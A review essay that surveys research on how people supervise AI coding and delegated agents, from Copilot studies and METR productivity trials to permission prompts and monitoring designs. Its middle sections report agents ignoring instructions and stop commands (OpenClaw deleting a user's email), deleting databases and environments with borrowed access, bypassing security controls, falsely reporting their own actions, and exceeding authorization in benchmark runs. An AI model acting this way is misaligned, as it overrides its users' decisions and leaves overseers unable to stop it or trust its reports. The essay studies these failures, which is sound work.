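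In the study, programmers using Copilot spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking, prompting, waiting for suggestions and editing them took up 51.5% of the session. The programmers accepted 34% of the suggestions, but they sometimes pressed Tab to accept code they planned to check later. Counting acceptances therefore misses some of the control they exercised. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it can't show whether the checking took more time than the suggestions saved.

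### From the line to the plan

A coding agent can take a request, edit many files, run commands and return a finished change, so its user no longer decides on each line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use such agents, lists what developers decide instead: what to delegate, how independently the agent may work, when to intervene, which actions to approve, and whether to accept the code.

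*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how practitioners make permission decisions, contrasts two ways of working with agents, *vibe coding* and *spec-driven development*. Vibe coding originally meant describing a program in ordinary language and not reading the resulting code. In spec-driven development, people write or refine a structured specification that directs the agent's work.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied how experienced developers worked with agents between August and October 2025. They watched 13 developers work on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, and surveyed 99 others with an average of almost 13 years' experience. When the observed developers built new features, they wrote the plan themselves or revised one the agent had drafted. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but they never let the agent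 carry out more than six at once.

Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and checked whether the program worked. The paper's title slightly oversimplifies this, since these three controlled the agent without always knowing what it had written. As in the Copilot studies, people had the closest control over work they already understood.

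Huang and colleagues counted how many survey respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Writing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
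| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

Some of these refusals were based on what agents could do in 2025, and better models have probably changed developers' minds about old code. Others were about responsibility. One respondent reviewed the agent's code because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables", a reason that still applies when agents are more capable. The researchers had recruited respondents through AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied, so these limits came from people who mostly liked agents, rating their enjoyment of working with them at 5.1 out of 6.

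### What developers inspect

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents in four ways. They set limits and gave standing instructions in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

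The programmers rarely watched the agent run, because most had divided the work into small pieces that it finished quickly. In Huang's study, by contrast, four of the 13 developers followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. People may supervise more carefully when a researcher is observing them and asking questions.

Dhanorkar's participants reviewed code more or less closely depending on its purpose. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it behaved. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Several felt they had little control over how an agent did its work, even though they could configure, instruct and stop it.

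Developers found the agents' code hard to review because they had not written it. One developer who wanted to change a font size had to spend quite a while working out how the program set it. Corrections meant more reading, since an agent asked to fix one thing might have changed others. Developers therefore took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They could still reject anything, but these shortcuts made them less likely to notice problems.

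*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in with them at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents. For coding, they rely partly on Dhanorkar's interviews, which Passi also helped to analyse, so the two papers are not independent evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a separate study in which students who used coding agents initially did better on their tasks but understood the code less well. This supports the argument as it applies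 to people who are still learning, but doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

### Feeling faster

Most of the evidence on developers' control in these studies comes from developers' own accounts, and developers can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

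Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a 20% reduction.

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A developer who believed AI had saved 20% would think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The 19% figure comes from times the developers recorded themselves, so they had not lost track of time. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others. They misjudged how long a task would have taken under the other condition, which they never observed because they did each task only once.

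Screen recordings showed that when programmers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Some said AI made the work easier. Easier work may also feel quicker, though the trial did not test this.

Becker and colleagues did not ask how much control the developers felt they had. But if experienced people can be wrong by about 40 percentage points about something they were timing, their impression of how well they supervise an agent also needs checking against what they do. The trial was small, and the developers knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

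### What changed with newer models

In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
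| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept working without AI.

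Leaving tasks out of a trial can lower the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If she leaves out three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial shows a saving of only 2 hours out of 14, or 14%.

The pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved 6% of developers' time across all tasks in the second trial, and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

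Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown of that period is a poor guide to what they do for developers now. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. The research group Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by AI models.

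It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very important.

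Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing Becker's developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. Becker's was the only study METR knew of that had compared developers' beliefs about AI's effect on their work with its measured effect. Developers who are now much faster may still overestimate their speedup.

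### Is the programmer still a pilot?

GitHub introduced Copilot as a partner in pair programming. Bird, Ford and colleagues explain in *Taking Flight with Copilot* that one partner, the driver, writes the code, while the other, the navigator, directs the work and reviews it. In 2022, programmers were usually the drivers, and Copilot did little navigating because it only suggested what to type next. Developers who use agents have become the navigators. They describe what they want and review the code the agent writes.

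"Copilot" can still be the right word after this change of roles. Sellen and Horvitz considered it essential that the human make the critical decisions and hand out the tasks, and the developers in Huang's study did both. They also understood their projects well enough to correct the agent, at least when working in their own field.

Programmers who mainly approve finished work are closer to inspectors than to pilots. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and company reports, Google said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 merged changes a week with no human-written code.

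The same review reports data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. This is what one would expect if agents produced code faster than people could check it, though the data can't prove that AI caused the problems, since the companies may have changed in other ways too.

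*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from a different description, Thomas Sheridan's *supervisory control*, in which a person plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The researchers watched experienced developers use agents on their own tasks and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the work.

"Supervision" describes most work with coding agents at the end of 2026 better than "copilot" does. It covers planning and review without suggesting that the human is at the controls throughout or could do the whole job alone. "Copilot" still suits a tool that finishes a line its user has begun. The product name GitHub Copilot no longer distinguishes such a tool from an agent, since two of the developers Huang's team observed were using it as an agent.

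### Beyond programming

Programmers can test an agent's code before anyone depends on it, see which lines it changed, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Someone who lets an agent answer emails has no equivalent test for whether a reply is tactful, and can't take it back once the recipient has read it. The freedom that programmers give their agents is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom an email agent should have.

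These safeguards have limits even in programming. A test detects only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for, and the agent may have written the tests itself. Restoring old code does not bring back lost data, and Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent made by Replit that erased a database.

Work other than programming can be quicker to review. A user can read a three-sentence email in seconds, but a developer may need hours to understand a change that affects dozens of files. Having too much to read may therefore be less of a problem with a single email than with a long report or an agent that sends hundreds of emails a day.

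People in other jobs probably make the same misjudgement as the developers in Becker's trial, because it did not depend on anything special about code. People who write a report with an agent don't also write it without one, so they have to guess how long it would have taken them alone. They would probably find it harder than the developers did to discover that their guess was wrong, since few of them time their work or choose at random which tasks to do with an agent.

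Tests are least useful for decisions that have several defensible answers. The analysts in Anthropic's trial made far fewer serious errors with an agent, but mostly adopted its preferences on such questions. Developers face similar choices about program design, which many of Huang's respondents chose to make themselves. In jobs that consist mostly of such choices, running tests and restoring old versions would do little to keep people in control.

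## How do agents depart from what the user wanted?

An agent can finish a task and still do things along the way that its user did not want. Programmers can often undo this by restoring an earlier version, but many other people cannot. In February 2026, OpenClaw, the agent that Pochampally's students used, began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta whose job was to make AI systems act as people intend.

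### The deleted email

Yue had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her post, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), she had added "don't action until I tell you to". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox and later called using it on her real inbox a "rookie mistake".

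A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the real inbox exceeded that limit. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier part of the session, which developers call compaction, and Yue says this lost her instruction. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands. She finally ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

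Yue lost control in three independent ways. First, the limit she had set stopped affecting what the agent did. She had stated it clearly and seen it work, so she had good reason to feel in control. Her test could not have revealed the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed something. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later replied "I violated it". Yue had just told it what it had done, so this reply is weak evidence about the cause.

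Yue's commands to stop OpenClaw also failed. Readers told her that it would have obeyed a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If so, she had a working control but did not know the exact word for it. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's commands are now in OpenClaw's documentation. The phrase still has to be the entire message, so "stop deleting my email" would presumably not work.

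The third loss was that Yue found out only after the agent had begun deleting. She was watching the chat, but someone who had put the phone away would not have known to type "stop", even if the command would have worked.

Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One of the agent's commands was labelled as moving old messages to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

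### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines other ways agents disappoint the people who delegate to them. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for *agentic delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from its user's expectations. These failures can occur even when the task succeeds, as in delegation regret. The study excluded service outages, general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

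The MANDATE taxonomy sorts failures into 23 categories in seven groups. To build it, researchers first read posts until they had 15 failures from each community, and drew up a list of categories from these 120 posts. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search larger and larger samples for failures that did not fit the list. They reviewed its suggestions themselves and added six categories.

GPT-5.1 then classified all the posts. It found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts (2.7% of the total). Two of the researchers had labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. By their labels, 95% of the failures the model reported were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures present (both figures are averages across categories). The table shows the categories most directly relevant to control.

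| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected procedure, such as an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Gave a false account of its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
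| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Gave sub-agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

In the largest category, at 15.4%, agents kept running without making progress. This wastes the user's time and money, but it doesn't usually override a decision.

Ignored instructions and abandoned plans together account for about a quarter of the reports. In many of these cases, the user had stated a rule or reviewed a plan, as designers ask users to do, and the agent did not follow it. Work outside the task is different because the user may never have mentioned a limit. For example, one agent was supposed to give advice but started rewriting the document instead. MANDATE classifies failures by what the user experienced, so Yue's case would count as an ignored instruction even if the agent no longer had the instruction.

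### Why these shares are not rates

The 13.0% is the share of failures in these posts in which agents ignored instructions, not the share of all tasks. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, and people are more likely to post about some failures than others. Suppose agents ignore a minor instruction in one task in 100 and delete something important in one in 10,000. If users post about one in 1,000 of the ignored instructions and one in ten of the deletions, a million tasks will produce ten posts about each, even though ignored instructions are 100 times as common.

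Complaints about agents acting without permission outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This doesn't show that agents ask too rarely, because few people would bother to post about an annoyance as small as a needless question.

The posts also come mostly from people who use agents to write code. The community for Anthropic's Claude supplied 28% of all the posts and 46% of those describing a failure. These shares could reflect how its members use Reddit as much as how Claude behaves. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to find kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each kind is.

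Over the 18 months, the category of complaints that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reports. The share for wasted resources and poor judgement about when to stop rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks, on which the models could waste more time and money.

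The falling share of reports about ignored instructions or plans may plausibly reflect better agents, but the share can also fall while the number of failures stays the same. If 31 of 100 reports concern such failures one month and 31 of 150 do later, the share drops from 31% to 21% without any improvement. The communities' members may also have changed. The trend shows that users' complaints shifted from disobedience towards waste, but it doesn't show how often agents disobeyed.

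### What users notice and remember

In July and August 2026, the same researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegated tasks to agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Participants first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Each then read about five of the 23 kinds of failure, each with a scenario based on real posts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to work only in the payments folder and catches it editing files elsewhere. Participants said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated it from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy it would be to notice.

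Only 36 of the 73 people recalled a specific delegation failure unaided, and their answers covered 14 categories. People then read scenarios describing failures, and each of the 23 scenarios had at least one reader who reported having experienced it. The most striking case was excessive praise or apology, which nobody had brought up but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced. Neither how often people recalled a kind of failure nor its share of the Reddit reports correlated with how many people had experienced it (−0.06 and 0.03).

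The comparison makes people's memories look somewhat worse than they are. The opening question asked for one experience, so someone who described an ignored instruction had no reason to add that the agent also flattered her. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the prevalence estimates are imprecise. Still, a company that asks customers what went wrong will probably hear about only some of the failures they have seen.

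People tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the categories. They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 for severity on average, compared with 1.93 for asking needless questions. They also rated taking a consequential action without asking and falsely reporting completed work as both serious and hard to spot.

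The ratings were opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether people would miss the failures in practice. People may also have judged some failures severe because they were hidden. But if the ratings are roughly right, users can easily see when an agent asks too many questions but may never learn that it switched off a safeguard. Their sense of control would then depend mostly on the agent's less serious faults.

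People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this with other research in which people give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced. Another likely reason is that the survey recruited current users, so it missed people who had given up on agents after a serious failure. People also cannot report failures they never discovered, so the true number whose agent bypassed a security control could be higher than the five of 17 who reported it.

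After a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures described by people who had experienced the failure. That helps if the old instructions were unclear, but Yue's instruction was already clear.

Researchers have not studied these failures in proportion to how many users encounter them. Mittal and colleagues identified 214 landmarks of research activity, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. Only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and are judged by that user's expectations. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the researchers found only three papers on preventing this, none about delegated agents. Research on leaks of private information was well established, although only one of 14 participants had experienced a leak. Leaks can do far more harm than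 stalled agents, so it is reasonable that they have received more research.

### Permission that outlasts its purpose

Evidence comes from users' complaints and from public records of accidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two databases, most of them based on news reports, into 12 kinds of failure. An incident can count under more than one kind. Seven of the 12 kinds concern what users could limit, notice, stop or undo. The paper also separates incidents in which a person took part at every step (low autonomy) from those in which the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

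| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond the current request | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| There was no time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| Permission stretched beyond its original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
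| Nobody could undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |

The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, so these counts are not rates either. "Agent" here covers chatbots and voice assistants as well as programs that act alone, and 453 of the incidents involved low autonomy.

Wang and colleagues cite Yue's case as a failed attempt to stop an agent. In another incident, a coding agent run through Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed deletion. Even with an instant stop command, a user who took ten seconds to understand what was happening would have been too late.

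The token also illustrates a problem that MANDATE has no separate category for. Users complain about extra work on the current task, whereas permission can outlast the purpose it was granted for. Wang and colleagues call this *overextension of delegated authority*. Microsoft Copilot, for example, still had copies of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories and went on returning material from them after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

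The consequences can be larger when an agent acts. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with the elevated access of an engineer at AWS, the company's cloud business, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Kiro received the engineer's access all at once, whereas Wang and colleagues define overextension as gradual. The case still fits their more general point that an agent can use a person's authority for decisions that the person never made.

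Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, and take this as a warning against relying on low autonomy for safety. They acknowledge that the overlap is partly due to their broad categories, which cover both a photo editor that changes someone's skin colour and an agent that buys eggs when asked only to find cheap ones. Buying eggs costs money, and some of the high-autonomy actions could not be reversed.

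### How often agents exceed their authority

Kiro had the access to delete the environment, but nobody had asked it to. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when they can do more than their users have authorised. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks.

For each task, an "authorization contract" has three parts:

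- the user's instruction;
- the criteria for completing the task;
- the actions that count as exceeding the user's authority.

In one test task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. If it posts a question and then finds the right fix, it has completed the task but exceeded its authority. The post counts as a violation even if it does no harm.

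The agents worked in a simulated environment that did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them. A simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, but never volunteered where the limits were. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authority.

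Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. Agents exceeded their authority almost as often with more reasoning (19.1%) as with less (19.3%).

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what they authorised in one of them. This overstates the result, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agents to overstep. Everyday tasks may give agents far fewer reasons to do so. On the other hand, the test counted only the forbidden actions listed in advance, so it may have missed other ways in which agents exceeded their authority. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, which left little opportunity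 for an instruction to disappear as Yue's did.

The pressure to overstep was often ordinary. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure was innocent and 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. This may be partly because developers have worked hard to make models resist malicious instructions. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Testing only for harm would have missed more than a third of the violations.

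Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easier to recognise, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevented violations. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal. Real people are less dependable, as Anthropic found when most of its Claude Code testers let a dangerous command through.

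## Do plans, approvals and displays of the agent's choices restore control?

An agent's request for permission protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to and still bother to think about it. Designers have tried letting people edit the agent's plan, changing when and how it asks for permission, and displaying the choices it made without asking.

### Sharing the plan

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a document editor in which a researcher and an agent work from the same plan. When the researcher asks a question, the agent writes a list of steps into her notes, such as finding papers and comparing their methods. She can reword, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or to herself. She can run the whole plan at once, or run one step at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it. On the five-level scale of autonomy, which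 Feng also helped write, she is a collaborator.

In a laboratory study, 16 computer science researchers each did one task from their own projects with Cocoa and another with a chat window that ran the same agent. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session changing the agent's output and 34% passively reading it, compared with 3% and 54% in the chat.

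The median ease-of-use rating was slightly lower for Cocoa, at 4 against 4.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer without making it harder to use. However, a sample of 16 people is too small to rule out a moderate drop in ease of use.

The ratings measure how much control participants felt they had. Participants also edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15, which is some evidence of actual control. The study did not measure whether these changes led to better research, and participants rated the two systems as equally useful.

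Participants in He's study also edited plans readily, but didn't get better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Cocoa might do better because people see the result of each step before they run the next, so they can notice problems that weren't apparent in the plan. Its users were also working on their own research, so they could recognise a missing paper or an irrelevant topic.

In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the work for themselves, typically strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea. A short test can therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves, though the seven who agreed to continue may have been those who liked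 Cocoa most.

### Asking at the right moment

A plan can't settle everything, so many agents also ask for permission as they work. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people plan web tasks with an agent and then decides which of the agent's actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval.

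This follows the logic of Horvitz's threshold, since asking interrupts the user and is most worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to undo. But users may also object to actions that don't need undoing. For example, they may not want an agent to read their private messages, even though scrolling through them changes nothing important on the screen.

Judging actions one by one also misses the harm they can do together. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval prompt that links the requested action to earlier ones, so that people can see their combined effect.

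### What people do with the prompts

Better permission prompts help only if people read them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
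| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result afterwards | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |

These figures probably overstate how carefully the respondents review permission requests. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may also be overrepresented.

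The interviews help explain why attention fades. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but after seeing so many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third almost stopped reviewing work when a deadline was a few hours away. The best behavioural evidence is still Anthropic's test, in which the more requests people had already seen, the less often they refused a dangerous command.

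Users who approve actions without reading them can also mislead software that learns from them. If a system treats 50 quick approvals as a preference, it may stop asking about something the user never considered. The researchers therefore warn against using repeated approvals as evidence of what someone wants.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions, but 61.7% said they would never give it sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. They were thinking mostly of coding agents. Someone who wants an agent to answer email has to lift the restriction on email first.

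Careful reading would not have prevented every problem the practitioners described. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent also changed others. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "No" can mean "don't use this command" or "don't try to do this at all", and a prompt with only two buttons doesn't let the user specify which.

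### Setting the rules oneself

People could avoid many prompts by stating in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tasks afterwards. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing the trip publicly.

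The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the request. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | User decides on every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
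|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Most of what they wrote (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action and 46% in the group with model review.

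Part of this difference may come from who saw the prompts. A person who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were already more open to such requests. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, because that figure includes everything the rules blocked automatically. People may have approved requests because they assumed their rules had already screened out the bad ones, but Yan did not ask them why.

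Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people whose rules led the assistant to ask about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, as many real travellers would. It is harder to explain why 17 of the 23 people asked about reading private messages agreed, but the messages were invented, so nobody's privacy was at stake.

All three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked varied by 20 percentage points. This is one of the clearest cases of a design changing users' actual control without a matching change in how much control they felt.

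Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had finished, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar without these people, though that left only 16 in the group. A real system would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan's classifier would have missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### Watching and drifting away

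Someone can write sensible rules and answer every prompt without knowing what choices the agent makes between prompts. Watching the agent is the obvious way to find out. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company to describe their most recent waits for an agent.

Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. More often they found its running commentary too dense to follow and felt they were wasting time. One participant without a technical background couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

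Eleven users had switched to another work task while they waited for the agent, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. They couldn't tell whether the agent would need five seconds or an hour, so they kept checking on it or forgot about it for too long. Earlier research on monitoring had found that people are poor at watching for rare events, and these users also couldn't predict when the event would happen.

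Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main conversation in which a second language model writes two short lists. One contains decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, such as the formula for working out how many dishes a party needs. The other suggests ideas to explore, such as tracking guests' allergies. Users can ask questions and prepare their next instruction in the panel, but nothing they do there changes the agent's work until they send the instruction.

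Sixteen people, also from a large technology company, tested Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. Each did one task of about 15 minutes with the panel and another without it. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent away from the agent's page | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
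| Progress made while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Involvement in what the agent was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considering alternatives one would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

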